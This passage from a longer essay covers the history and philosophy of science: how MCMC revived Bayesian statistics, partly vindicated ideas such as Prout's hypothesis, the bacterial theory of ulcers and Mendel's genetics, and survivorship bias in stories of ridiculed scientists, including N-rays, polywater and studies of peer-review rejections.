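The essay example is easy because P(D) is a sum over two authors. When the unknowns are continuous quantities, called parameters, the sum must cover every combination of their values. A crude method is to try 10 values of each, which takes 10 evaluations for one parameter, 100 for two, and 10 to the power d for d parameters. A computer that does a million evaluations a second would take under three hours for 10 parameters and about three million years for 20.

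Useful models often have far more than 20 parameters. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, and his colleagues estimated how income affects voting in each American state, using a model that gave each state its own starting level and slope. That model has about 100 parameters, so a grid would need 10^100 points, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Before the 1990s, Bayesians had partial remedies for the difficulty of their calculations. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, at Harvard Business School, worked out conjugate priors, chosen so that the algebra had an exact solution. Mosteller and Wallace revived an approximation method devised by Laplace. But critics could fairly object that a prior chosen for its algebra no longer described anyone's knowledge.

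Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, avoids the sum altogether. Instead of visiting every combination of values, a computer takes a random walk among them and spends more time where the posterior probability is higher. In its original form, each step works as follows:

1. Propose a move from the current values to some others.
2. Multiply the prior by the probability of the data at the proposed values, and divide by the same product at the current ones.
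3. If the ratio is 1 or more, move. If it is less than 1, move with that probability, and otherwise stay and count the current values again.

In the essay example the products were 0.3 for Hamilton and 0.1 for Madison. A walk that always proposes the other author will move from Madison to Hamilton every time, and from Hamilton to Madison one time in three. In the long run it makes as many moves in one direction as in the other, so if x is the share of steps spent on Hamilton, then x/3 = 1 − x, and x is 3/4. This matches the 75 per cent from the theorem, but the walk doesn't require calculating the total of 0.4, because it cancels in the ratio of the two products.

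With two authors this saves no computation, but with 100 parameters it makes the calculation possible. A 1990 paper by Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith promoted Gibbs sampling, a variant that redraws one parameter at a time while holding the others fixed. Updating 100 parameters 10,000 times each takes a million draws. MCMC still needs care, because the walk can get stuck in one region for a long time and no general test proves that it has run long enough.

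### Why it took until 1990

The idea was 37 years old by then. Nicholas Metropolis and his colleagues published the step described above in 1953, for a physics problem with hundreds of dimensions, and ran it for four to five hours on an early computer at Los Alamos. W. K. Hastings brought it into statistics in 1970. In *A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Robert and Casella (2008) write that statisticians were slow to adopt it because they lacked computing power, knew little about Markov chains (random processes in which each step depends only on the current position), and doubted that the method would be practical. In 1975 Julian Besag, who had come close to inventing Gibbs sampling, thought the technique was unlikely to help in most situations.

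Robert and Casella agree that earlier computers could not have handled most of the problems that people now solve this way. But as with neural networks, slow hardware explains only part of the delay, because by their account all the components of the method existed by the mid-1980s. Martin Tanner and Wing Wong published essentially the same ingredients in 1987, with little effect. The method seemed to apply only to missing data, and the mathematics was difficult. Gelfand and Smith followed their paper with a series of worked applications, and from about 1991 people who did not want to write their own program could use BUGS.

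Tanner and Wong (2011), in *From EM to Data Augmentation*, argue that the deeper reason for the delay was that problems in statistics had a different structure from those in physics. They say the two fields' methods were brought together only in the 1980s, when researchers combined the physicists' simulations with a way of rewriting statistical models to include unobserved quantities. Tanner and Wong took this step themselves, so they may overrate it, but their account explains why statisticians could know about a physicists' algorithm and see no use for it.

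### Was the argument won?

Some Bayesians would say that the method returned because they were right. *Dennis Lindley's "Philosophy of Statistics"* (2012) collects passages stating that uncertainty should be described by probabilities and handled by the rules of probability, which leaves no room for a rival theory of inference. Abraham Wald gave this view unexpected support in the 1940s. Starting from frequentist standards, he proved that, roughly, the only decision rules worth considering are those someone could reach by choosing a prior and applying Bayes' theorem.

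The dates are evidence against this explanation of the return. Wald's and Savage's results were in print by 1954, and by 1962 Savage was predicting that statisticians would soon accept personal probability, but most did not. Frequentists dominated American statistics departments for several more decades, and Efron (1986) was still asking, in *Why Isn't Everyone a Bayesian?*, why most scientific data analysis was non-Bayesian. He gave four reasons: Fisher's methods produced answers almost automatically, the frequentist schools paid more attention to building models, Neyman's school could break a complicated problem into parts, and frequentists had established themselves as the objective side. Only the last reason concerned philosophy. A reader quoted in *The Efron transition?* (2017) says that over three decades Efron himself went from finding Bayesian methods less practical to recommending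 them.

Statistical practice changed within a few years of MCMC. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, likewise attribute the rise of Bayesian methods in applied work to new ways of calculating the posterior. In both this revival and the decline of the 1920s, most statisticians changed their practice when a usable tool became available. The objection to flat priors was known for decades before Fisher, and Savage had argued for personal priors decades before Gelfand and Smith.

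Still, the philosophical work helped. Physicists had used the algorithm since 1953, but not for Bayesian statistics. Adrian Smith, who did much to bring it to statisticians, had worked with Lindley on Bayesian models with many parameters in the early 1970s, so he already had problems that needed it. Without a few people who took priors seriously when it was unfashionable, somebody would probably still have found this use for MCMC, but perhaps much later.

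The dispute about priors continues, partly among Bayesians themselves. Some follow Savage and treat a prior as personal opinion, while others continue Jeffreys's search for priors that express ignorance. Fienberg calls that search a quest for the holy grail and notes that every proposal brings papers pointing out its inconsistencies. In a second article, *Does it Make Sense to be an "Objective Bayesian"?*, Fienberg (2006) doubts that both camps amount to schools of thought. Bayesians and frequentists have not settled their differences either. Neyman was still replying to critics of his approach in 1977, and Kadane (2020) writes that attempts at a middle ground have failed because the two sides disagree about what is fixed and what is random.

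Gelman and Shalizi go further and reject the philosophy that usually accompanies the method. On the standard view, a Bayesian assigns probabilities to competing models, and the data raise the probability of the true one. But Gelman's group never calculated the probability that a model was true in its voting study. The group fitted one model, found that it matched the survey data badly and built a better one, which showed that rich and poor voters differ far more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. Gelman and Shalizi treat the prior as part of the model, which the data can show to be wrong. This answers Fisher better than any formula for a prior that represents ignorance, at least when there are enough data to check the prior. They admit that theirs is a minority view. If they are right, the usefulness of Bayesian methods does not vindicate the best-known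 argument for them.

Adoption has been wide but incomplete. Wasserman (2008), in *Why isn't Everyone a Bayesian?*, listed biology, medicine and physics among the many fields that used Bayesian techniques, but judged that frequentist thinking still dominated statistics itself. Gelman (2025), in *the rise and fall of bayesian statistics*, dates "Peak Bayes" to around 2010. He writes that the amount of Bayesian work has grown a great deal over the past twenty years, but that statistics and machine learning together have grown faster, so its share has fallen. That is a setback if vindication is measured by market share, but market share is not evidence of whether the method works.

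## Partial vindication and the rewriting of history

Bayesian methods and continental drift were both partially vindicated. Bayesian methods returned to use while the argument about priors continued, and scientists came to accept that continents move but not that they plough through the sea floor. To judge how much of an idea was vindicated, one can list the claims its supporters were making when the community gave it up, and compare each with what scientists now accept. The list has to come from the old papers, because a list drawn from the modern theory would contain only claims that succeeded.

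A partly vindicated idea is best judged by whether it was right about what specialists disputed at the time. Counting its surviving claims is less reliable, since anybody can split one claim into three. Geologists in the 1920s disputed whether continents move sideways at all. Wegener was right that they do, so it is fair to credit him even though he was wrong about the forces and speeds.

It can also be hard to say whether a revived idea is the same idea, because it may keep the old name but make different claims, or make the old claims under a new name. If the new claims resemble the old ones, their success is evidence that the dropped idea was right. If the people who revived the idea learned from those who had worked on it before, that is evidence that the earlier work helped to bring it back, which matters more to someone deciding whether to keep such work going. The neural networks of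 the 1980s both resembled earlier ones and drew on the work behind them, but a revived idea can do one without the other.

### Prout's whole numbers

In 1815 William Prout, an English doctor, claimed in an anonymous paper that the atomic weights of the elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. He later suggested that the other elements consist of hydrogen. Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, which reprints the paper with notes, describes it as "full of unwarranted assumptions".

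Equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules, so the densities of gases can be used to compare the weights of their molecules. Hydrogen is so light that Prout despaired of weighing it accurately, and he calculated its density from that of ammonia instead. Two volumes of ammonia contain three volumes of hydrogen and one of nitrogen. If air has a density of 1, ammonia 0.5902 and nitrogen 0.9722, the density of hydrogen is

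(2 × 0.5902 − 0.9722) / 3 = 0.0694.

By Prout's figures, oxygen was 16 times as dense as hydrogen, and nitrogen 14 times as dense. His value for hydrogen improved on the 0.073 another chemist had measured, and is very close to the modern one.

Prout got chlorine to fit by assuming that the published density of hydrochloric acid gas was a little too low. Raising it put chlorine at "exactly 36 times" hydrogen. In the same table he printed other chemists' measurements, which work out at about 35.3 for chlorine, 23.3 for sodium and 39.3 for potassium. These were closer to the true values than Prout's 36, 24 and 40.

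Later chemists settled on an atomic weight of about 35.45 for chlorine. An atom built from whole hydrogen atoms could weigh 35 or 36 units, but not 35.45, so some chemists proposed a building block half or a quarter as heavy as hydrogen. Every number is within an eighth of some multiple of a quarter, so each smaller unit made the hypothesis harder to refute and less informative. Lakatos admired the programme, though he might have been expected to call this degeneration. It is also doubtful that Prout's hypothesis was abandoned, because many chemists who disbelieved it kept measuring atomic weights with increasing accuracy to test it.

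The explanation came from physics. Francis Aston, at Cambridge, built an instrument called the mass spectrograph, which uses electric and magnetic fields to sort charged atoms by mass and records each mass as a separate line on a photographic plate. In *The Constitution of the Elements* (1919), Aston reported that chlorine was "unquestionably mixed". His fuller account, *Isotopes and Atomic Weights*, describes strong lines at 35, 36, 37 and 38 and no trace of one at 35.46, then the accepted atomic weight. He attributed the lines at 36 and 38 to chlorine atoms that had each picked up a hydrogen atom. Chlorine is therefore a mixture of two isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. About 76 per cent of chlorine atoms have a mass near 35 and about 24 per cent a mass near 37, so the average is

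0.76 × 35 + 0.24 × 37 = 35.48.

The small remaining difference arises because the two masses are about 34.97 and 36.97, which brings the average down to 35.45. No single chlorine atom weighs 35.45 units. Chemists had not seen this because chemical methods give only the average weight of a very large number of atoms, as Squires explains in *Francis Aston and the mass spectrograph*. Isotopes of an element also behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so purifying a sample of chlorine did not separate them.

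Prout was still wrong about a good deal. Atoms are not made of hydrogen atoms. The nucleus of the lighter chlorine isotope contains 17 protons, which are hydrogen nuclei, but also 18 neutrons, which are not. Atomic masses are also not exact multiples of hydrogen's. BMSS's *Francis William Aston* states Aston's rule that, once the mass of the oxygen isotope is fixed, the other isotopes have masses that are "very nearly whole numbers". Prout's unit, the hydrogen atom, works much less well. The lighter chlorine isotope weighs about 34.7 times as much as a hydrogen atom, because protons and neutrons weigh slightly less bound together in a nucleus than apart.

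Later physics found that single atoms have nearly whole-number masses because they contain a whole number of similar parts. This is close enough to Prout's hypothesis to count as a partial vindication, but it developed largely independently of it. Aston came to chlorine after separating the isotopes of neon, using an instrument that owed nothing to Prout's defenders. The defenders contributed mainly by helping to measure chlorine's atomic weight so precisely that the value needed explaining.

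### Who gave up the bacterial theory of ulcers?

A peptic ulcer is a sore in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. On the standard account, doctors in the first half of the twentieth century had two rival explanations for ulcers, excess acid and bacteria. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and reported no bacteria in their stomach linings. Researchers then dropped the bacterial hypothesis for about thirty years, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found *Helicobacter pylori*, which turned out to be the major cause of ulcers. They received a Nobel Prize in 2005. In a history written with colleagues, Marshall says Palmer's words closed the subject "as if frozen in ice". Philosophers such as Kevin Zollman have used the case as an example of how one misleading result can divert an entire field.

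Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, examined ulcer research from before Palmer. They searched PubMed, a database of medical literature, for English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of peptic ulcers, and obtained 162 that they could analyse. They searched these for words containing "bacter" or "spiroch" (spirochetes are spiral bacteria) and read the surrounding text. Only four papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those listed them among other causes. The string "acid" appeared in 145 papers.

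They also ran a broader search, which gives another reason to doubt Palmer's influence. Of 2,579 papers on peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953, 10 matched a search for bacteria, compared with 13 of 3,251 from 1954 to 1964. The share was 0.4 per cent in both periods, so there was hardly any interest in bacteria for Palmer to reduce.

Researchers had several reasons for showing little interest in bacteria as a cause of ulcers. Fenton Turck had blamed a bacterium called *Bacillus coli* in the 1900s, but others could not reproduce his findings. Edward Rosenow then blamed streptococci that spread through the blood from infected teeth and tonsils, and recommended removing the sources of infection by surgery. His results could not be replicated either, and it became clear that surgeons could not remove every possible source. Meanwhile, treatments aimed at acid seemed to work. In 1943 Lester Dragstedt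 introduced an operation that cut the nerve controlling acid secretion, and it remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Many doctors also blamed stress, especially when ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War.

Radomski and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits of their 2021 study. PubMed contains few papers from 1943 and 1944, and the search left out work in other languages. The two search terms would also have missed a paper that mentioned only "streptococci" or "infection", although it would be odd for an article on bacterial causes never to use the word "bacteria". More importantly, the study begins in 1943, so it cannot show when the decline happened. Radomski and colleagues leave open whether the hypothesis faded gradually, collapsed at some earlier point or had never been popular, in which case there was no abandonment to explain.

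In *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, Šešelja and Straßer try to judge from what researchers knew in the 1950s whether the bacterial hypothesis still deserved work. Palmer had stained his samples with haematoxylin and eosin, which show tissue structure very well but spiral bacteria poorly. Warren and Marshall later used a silver stain. Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron had already found spirochetes in the stomachs of ulcer patients in 1940 and pointed out the advantage of silver, in a paper that Palmer cited.

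Zollman wrote that we can hardly criticise the researchers who gave up the hypothesis. Šešelja and Straßer disagree, and they have the stronger case for the 1950s. Freedberg and Barron's study was small and inconclusive, but repeating Palmer's study with a silver stain would have needed only a pathologist and some tissue samples, so continuing to neglect the hypothesis was a mistake. Dropping it may still have been reasonable at first. If most researchers did so in the 1920s or 1930s, it was after two failed attempts to identify the germ and before Freedberg and Barron's paper, and nobody seems to have assessed the hypothesis on the evidence available then.

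The bacterial hypothesis was also only partly vindicated. Bacteria cause most ulcers, but not the bacteria that Turck and Rosenow had in mind, and Rosenow had looked in the wrong part of the body. The acid theorists were also partly right, because reducing acid helps ulcers heal. Most people who carry *Helicobacter* never develop an ulcer, which fits the view, already common in the 1940s, that several causes act together.

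### Mendel before and after 1900

Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brno, is the most famous neglected scientist. In the usual account, he discovered the laws of heredity by crossing peas, published them in 1866 and was ignored until 1900, when Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak independently rediscovered them.

Mendel crossed plants that differed in a single trait, such as yellow and green seeds. All the offspring showed the same form of the trait, which he called dominant. When he let those plants fertilise themselves, about a quarter of the next generation showed the other form again. He explained this by supposing that a hybrid carries an element for each form, A and a, and passes on one or the other with equal probability. A quarter of the next generation then gets AA, half gets one of each, and a quarter gets aa. Because A is dominant, plants with AA look the same as plants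 with one of each, which gives a 3 to 1 ratio of the dominant form to the other.

Brannigan (1979), in *The Reification of Mendel*, disputes most of the legend. Local newspapers reported Mendel's 1865 lectures favourably, and the society that published his paper sent its journal to 138 addresses at home and abroad. Several botanists cited him before 1900. Wilhelm Focke cited him 15 times in an 1881 book on plant hybrids, but treated Mendel's results as similar to what earlier breeders had already found. This was partly true, because several of those breeders had seen one form of a trait dominate and the other reappear in a later generation.

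Brannigan also denies that Mendel set out to found a science of heredity. He places Mendel in a tradition of hybridists asking whether crossing could create new species. Mendel's paper ends with several pages on experiments in turning one species into another. Mendel also gave a formula for how many combinations of traits will breed true, which is 2 to the power n for n traits, or 128 for the seven he studied in peas. A botanist interested in new stable forms would naturally want that number. Robert Olby reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Mendel No Mendelian?*, and other historians followed him.

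Brannigan traces the legend to a dispute over priority. De Vries's first published account of the 3-to-1 ratio, in the spring of 1900, did not mention Mendel. Correns received a copy on 21 April and had his own paper ready by the evening of the 22nd. In it he credited the discovery to Mendel, who had died 16 years earlier. This meant that neither Correns nor de Vries had priority, even though de Vries had published before Correns. In England, William Bateson then used Mendel's results to support his side in an argument over whether evolution proceeds by jumps. De Vries himself thought Mendel overrated and refused to sign a petition for a memorial to him.

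Some of the ideas credited to Mendel were not in his paper in that form. Correns admitted that Mendel had not formulated the laws as Correns did. According to the SHiPS Resource Center, a site for science teachers, geneticists stated a separate rule about how different traits combine only after finding exceptions to it. Mendel's later experiments with hawkweed did not show the pea pattern, because hawkweed often produces seed without fertilisation. His contemporaries therefore had some reason to think that the peas were a special case.

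Historians have not agreed on what Mendel intended, and may never agree. Van Dijk and colleagues (2018) note that the main biographies contain hardly any information about the years of his pea experiments. Müller-Wille and Orel, in *From Linnaean Species to Mendelian Factors* (2007), propose a compromise in which the hybridists' experiments led them, without their intending it, to concentrate on how individual traits are inherited. This seems more plausible than Brannigan's strongest claim, that Mendel's reputation was modest because he so resembled his contemporaries. Brannigan himself grants that nobody before Mendel had explained such ratios by the separation of elements in the sex cells. Geneticists after 1900 valued Mendel's work for this explanation, which Focke had passed over.

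Mendel's readers before 1900 mostly missed his paper's best idea. No research community worked on his explanation and then stopped, so its neglect does not count as abandonment.

### A villain, a date and a modern description

In both biology cases, the familiar history came largely from the people who had revived the idea. Radomski and colleagues trace the ulcer story to Warren and Marshall, and the belief that nobody knew of Mendel goes back to the three men who said they had rediscovered him. This could have happened without dishonesty, because scientists who have just revived an idea know the recent literature and a few old papers, and the last prominent paper against the idea is the easiest to find.

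Such histories tend to blame one or two people for an idea's decline, such as Palmer in the ulcer story and Minsky and Papert in the official history of *Perceptrons*. They then leave out the best reasons researchers had for giving up the idea. In these cases, those were the failed attempts to replicate Rosenow's work and the years Stanford engineers spent trying unsuccessfully to train a second layer. Without those failures, a decision that may have been sensible at the time looks like giving in to a bully, and the case is counted as a premature abandonment.

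Giving a single date for the abandonment distorts the history in a similar way. If everyone stopped in 1954, there must have been a thriving research programme in 1953, and the histories describe one without evidence. They thus present an idea that dwindled over decades, or never had many supporters, as one that a community dropped. The date also determines which evidence people should have considered. Freedberg and Barron's observations supported the bacterial hypothesis in 1954 but were not available in 1935.

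Historians often describe an old idea in its modern form, writing that Mendel discovered genes, that Prout anticipated the proton or that Wegener proposed plate tectonics. These descriptions leave out the claims that failed, so a partial vindication looks complete. If the description is loose enough, almost any discarded idea resembles something scientists now believe. For example, the ancient theory that everything is made of water could be credited with anticipating Prout's idea that all elements are made of hydrogen, since water contains hydrogen.

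Radomski and colleagues name Mendel's genetics, continental drift and the bacterial theory of ulcers as the most prominent examples of hypotheses that scientists prematurely abandoned or ignored. They think such cases are rare, because a scientific community usually splits over a disputed idea instead of rejecting it outright. Of the three, continental drift is the strongest example of premature abandonment. Nobody had taken up Mendel's explanation, so it could not be abandoned, and it is uncertain when researchers gave up the bacterial theory or whether they were wrong to do so at the time.

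Rewriting history can also hide real cases. When a later group reinvents an idea without knowing its history, as Rumelhart's group did with much of Werbos's method, the earlier work may not appear in any list of vindicated ideas until someone looks for it. Nobody has counted, but errors that add false cases probably outnumber errors that hide real ones, because stories about neglected geniuses are more fun to repeat.

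### When it is fair to name a precursor

Historians often distrust the search for precursors because it sorts past scientists by how closely they resemble present ones. Taken too far, this distrust would rule out saying that Mendel contributed to genetics, because he was thinking about hybrids. Nanay (2010) avoids this extreme in *Rational Reconstruction Reconsidered*. He argues that the history of scientific thought depends entirely on what individual scientists did and why, but can legitimately be described at its own level, without being reduced to their individual histories. On that view, a historian can trace how an explanation developed across several people's work even if none of them intended the result.

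This defence works well for abandoned ideas. To judge whether more work on an idea would have been productive, we need to know what it implied and how people could have tested it, much more than we need to know its author's aims. A breeder in 1870 could have repeated Mendel's crosses on other plants and counted the offspring, whatever Mendel had hoped to prove about species.

However, the precursor's text must contain the idea in a form that a reader of the time could have understood without knowing how things turned out. Prout's paper only partly meets this test. A reader in 1815 could see that he was claiming whole-number weights and a common building block, but could not have found isotopes in the paper. Mendel's paper does better, because it had such a reader. In 1874 Ivan Schmalhausen, a botany student in St Petersburg, discussed it in an appendix to his master's thesis, having come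 across it only after finishing his own experiments. Brannigan judges that Schmalhausen understood the separation of the elements in the sex cells and the ratios that follow from it.

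## Survivorship bias in stories of vindicated outsiders

Even if every history of a revived idea were accurate, the collection would still be misleading, because people choose which histories to tell after they know which ideas succeeded. Survivorship bias is the error of judging from cases known only because they succeeded. It is most harmful when someone defends a rejected theory by pointing out that Wegener was ridiculed too.

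On the medical blog Respectful Insolence (2017), its author calls this the "Galileo gambit" and finds it among supporters of alternative medicine, intelligent design and Holocaust denial. A columnist in the North Coast Journal heard Wegener's name twice in one week in defence of some maverick's theory, including a debunked claim about vaccines. Written out, the argument is:

1. Scientists ridiculed Wegener's idea.
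2. Wegener was right.
3. Scientists ridicule my idea.
4. So my idea is probably right.

The first premise is mostly true. Hughes, in *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*, quotes a president of the American Philosophical Society who called drift "Utter, damned rot!", though Wegener also had supporters from the start. The second is true of his main claim but false of several others. The third is often true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a single case proves only that a ridiculed idea can be right. To conclude that an idea is probably right, the speaker also needs the premise that most ridiculed ideas turn out to be right, and nobody who uses the argument offers evidence for it.

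Rejection would count in an idea's favour only if scientists rejected right ideas more often than wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they reject 30 per cent of right new ideas and 90 per cent of wrong ones. The Bayes factor for a rejected idea is then 0.3/0.9, so although these scientists make many mistakes, their rejection cuts the odds that the idea is right to a third of what they were.

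A more modest conclusion is that the idea deserves a hearing. Gradowski (2024), in *Fringe Theories*, argues that intolerance of fringe theories harms science, because scientists at first dismissed many theories that they now celebrate, which delayed important research. The history of continental drift supports her argument. But hearings take time, so the case for tolerance also depends on how many hopeless theories scientists would have to examine for each good one, and we can't learn that from the celebrated cases.

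### A thousand dropped ideas

Suppose researchers have dropped 1,000 ideas and later evidence vindicates 10 of them. Suppose also that writers tell the stories of 9 of those 10 and about 20 of the other 990. These numbers are invented.

| | Vindicated | Not vindicated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody tells the story | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| Nobody tells the story | 1 | 970 | 971 |
| All dropped ideas | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

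If 10 of 1,000 dropped ideas are later vindicated, and writers cover 90 per cent of the vindicated ideas but only 2 per cent of the others, a reader will hear about roughly 29 ideas, 9 of them vindicated. A given vindicated idea is about 45 times as likely to reach the reader as a given failure. Even if every story is accurate, the reader will conclude that 31 per cent of dropped ideas are vindicated, when the true share is 1 per cent.

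Hearing more stories doesn't remove the bias. If there were 10,000 dropped ideas and writers chose among them in the same way, the listener would hear 290 stories and again find that 31 per cent of the ideas were vindicated, but would be more confident in the result. To correct the figure, the listener has to know how writers choose stories or find a list of dropped ideas compiled without regard to outcome.

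Many real collections also leave out the failures. In *The Greatest “I Told You So” Moments in History*, Kaplan, a science journalist, presents his book about scientists who were "Ridiculed, Exiled, and Imprisoned for Being Right". That subtitle limits the book to ideas that were vindicated. Many more scientists could become the hero of such a story. For *Challenging dominant physics paradigms*, researchers contacted dozens of well-qualified scientists who dispute accepted physics, to ask how they deal with resistance. If one of them turns out to be right, a biographer will emphasise that resistance and have no reason to mention that the others met it too.

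### N-rays and polywater

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after the city. He said the rays passed through wood and aluminium and slightly brightened a small spark or a faintly glowing screen. Observers judged the brightness by eye in a dark room. More than 100 scientists, most of them French, published about 300 papers on N-rays, and some reported that nerves and muscles emitted the rays. Other scientists, especially abroad, saw no brightening.

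The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot in Nancy in 1904. Blondlot was using an aluminium prism to spread N-rays into a spectrum and reading out the position of each line. Wood quietly removed the prism in the dark, and Blondlot went on reading out the same positions. Wood published his account in *Nature* that September. Work on N-rays soon stopped outside France and within a few years stopped there too, though Blondlot never stopped believing in them.

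In the early 1960s the Soviet chemist Nikolai Fedyakin found that water condensed in very thin glass tubes behaved oddly. Boris Deryagin, who ran a well-known laboratory in Moscow, took over the work. He reported that the liquid, later called polywater, was up to 40 per cent denser than ordinary water and much thicker, with a lower freezing point and a higher boiling point. In 1969 an American group published spectra that seemed to show water molecules linked into a polymer, and hundreds of papers followed. The tubes yielded so little liquid that it was hard to analyse, but when chemists managed to, they found silica and other impurities. Denis Rousseau, at Bell Laboratories, showed that the infrared spectrum of polywater resembled that of his own sweat. In 1973 Deryagin conceded that impurities explained the results.

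By the end of 1905 most physicists had rejected N-rays, and by 1935 most geologists had rejected continental drift. The argument that a ridiculed idea may be right supports Blondlot and Wegener equally well. The difference was in the evidence. Blondlot's effect disappeared when somebody checked it without his knowledge, while anyone could still examine the matching rocks and fossils in 1935.

N-rays and polywater are also unusual failures. People remember them, along with cold fusion, because they make good stories. More typically, a failed idea ends when the last person working on it retires, and nobody writes a book about it. *Surprising things believed by extraordinary scientists* lists some lesser-known cases since 1900, in which an eminent scientist held a belief that most contemporaries thought completely misguided and that never caught on. Such lists are much rarer than lists of persecuted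 geniuses.

### Were the outsiders outside?

In *A Mind Can Be Open Without Being Empty*, Trefil, a physicist at George Mason University, disputes the image of the vindicated outsider as an isolated genius. He says that the Church, not other scientists, persecuted Galileo, and that scientists had debated whether the earth moves for a century before Galileo's popular books. He also describes Wegener as a leader of the German scientific establishment whose book German scientists debated widely. Trefil slightly exaggerates Wegener's standing, since Wegener was a young lecturer at Marburg when he proposed continental drift and rose to senior posts later. As a meteorologist, Wegener was an outsider to geology, but he was never a lone amateur.

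Trefil concludes that scientists were "quite right" to reject continental drift in the 1930s and 1940s. This is fair as a judgment about whether to accept the theory, but not about whether to work on it. He also draws the general lesson that scientists will give up a lifetime's beliefs if the data are good enough. His evidence is a case in which they eventually did, and one successful revival can't prove that scientists in general are either open-minded or closed-minded.

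A better test is to check every name on someone else's list. *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) does this for the first ten entries on a popular list of ridiculed and vindicated scientists. It accepts Hannes Alfvén, whose ideas about electrically charged gas in space were ignored by other physicists for about thirty years, and J Harlen Bretz, whom geologists scorned for decades for saying that a gigantic flood had carved the landscape of eastern Washington. It gives half a point each to Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, whose work on collapsing stars was attacked by Arthur Eddington, and Ernst Chladni, who argued that meteorites fall from space, for a total of three out of ten.

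Most of the other six entries turned out not to be clear cases of vindicated outsiders. Svante Arrhenius's examiners disliked his thesis on charged atoms in solution, but the leading chemist Wilhelm Ostwald travelled to Sweden to recruit him. Robert Bakker got the idea that dinosaurs were warm-blooded from his professor at Yale. According to the list itself, nobody ridiculed Crick and Watson.

At least one of these quick checks missed something. Slate Star Codex found no sign in short biographies that anyone had opposed Christian Doppler, but the mathematician Joseph Petzval publicly attacked Doppler's principle in Vienna in 1852. The tally would not change much, because by then others had confirmed the effect with sound, and Doppler was running an institute in the same city.

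Eight of the ten entries concern people who were studying or working at universities or major laboratories. The exceptions are Chladni, who earned his living by lecturing and was already well known for his work on acoustics, and John Logie Baird, who invented an early television. Baird comes closest to the stereotype of the lone outsider, and he convinced witnesses by showing them a television picture. *They laughed at Galileo* (2008), a physicist's blog post, goes too far in claiming that "to a truly excellent approximation" scientists never ridicule a lone genius who later overthrows them, and that Wegener is about the only modern exception. Alfvén and Bretz also have a fair claim to be exceptions. But both were university professors with training and colleagues, so their success offers little encouragement to someone who has neither.

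If scientists listen only to people with research positions and allies, however, then everyone who was vindicated will have had both, and we will have no record of any real outsiders who were right.

### Prizewinners' rejection letters

Academic studies of resistance can have the same defect as the popular lists. In 1961 the sociologist Bernard Barber published an article in *Science* on scientists' resistance to discovery, which he traced to their existing theories, their religious beliefs, differences in standing and rivalry between schools. In one of his cases, a British committee took the physicist Lord Rayleigh for a crank and rejected his paper because his name was missing from it, then found merit in the paper after learning who had written it. Barber's article helps explain why scientists resist new claims, but it cannot show how often they are wrong to, because he was collecting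 cases in which the resisted claim was a discovery.

Campanario (2009), in *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries*, chose his cases in the same way. He searched Nobel lectures, autobiographies and interviews, and found 19 future laureates who had met scepticism about their discoveries and 24 who had trouble with journal editors or referees. *Nature* and *Science* both rejected an early report by Kary Mullis on the polymerase chain reaction, now a standard way to copy DNA. In 1980 the US National Institutes of Health refused to fund Mario Capecchi's experiments on altering chosen genes. When he applied again in 1984 with evidence that the method worked, the reviewers began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice."

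Some of the rejections were milder than they sound. *Nature* returned Hans Krebs's 1937 paper on how cells obtain energy because it already had enough letters to fill its columns for seven or eight weeks, and it offered to keep his until the queue shortened. He sent it to another journal, which published it within two months. Campanario grants that some rejections were justified, since one referee had found real mistakes. He also says his sample was not systematic and cannot represent all laureates. More than 500 people had won science Nobels by then, so his 24 laureates are fewer than one in twenty, though others may have had rejections they never wrote about.

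A complete survey of laureates would still leave the main problem, because it would show only what share of great papers journals had rejected. A rejected author wants to know what share of rejected papers are great, and to find that out, somebody has to follow the rejected papers that won nothing as well.

### Following every submission

Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, examined 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. The journals accepted 62 and rejected 946. Siler and his colleagues traced 757 of the rejected manuscripts to other journals and counted how often later papers cited each one.

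On average, the editors and reviewers judged papers well. According to *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014), rejected papers tended to receive fewer citations than accepted ones, and the 722 that editors rejected without review tended to receive fewer than those that reviewers saw. Papers with lower reviewer scores also received fewer citations. But the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

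That last result is less striking than it sounds, because the journals had rejected about 92 per cent of the manuscripts that eventually appeared in print. If they had chosen at random, they would still have rejected all 14 of the top papers about one time in three. This only partly excuses the editors, who are supposed to do better than chance, and there is no sign that they did so with the most successful papers.

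The journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, but those 14 made up less than 2 per cent of the 757 rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Someone who interviewed only those 14 papers' authors would hear a story of rejection every time and might come to see rejection as a good sign.

Citations are a rough measure of quality because they show whether researchers used a paper, not whether it was right. Papers in *The Lancet* also attract some citations just because they appear there, which makes the editors' average record look better than it is. In *Peer review and gatekeeping*, Bloom (2014) replied as executive editor of *The BMJ* that its research editors choose papers for their likely effect on clinical practice and the breadth of their interest, not for future citations. Rejecting some of the 14 may therefore have been sensible. A journal's rejection also isn't the same as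 abandonment, since researchers carried on with those 757 papers and published them. The study's figures can't serve as a base rate for dropped ideas, but its design could be used to estimate one, given a list of dropped ideas drawn up before anyone knew which would return.

### Sound ideas that are missing too

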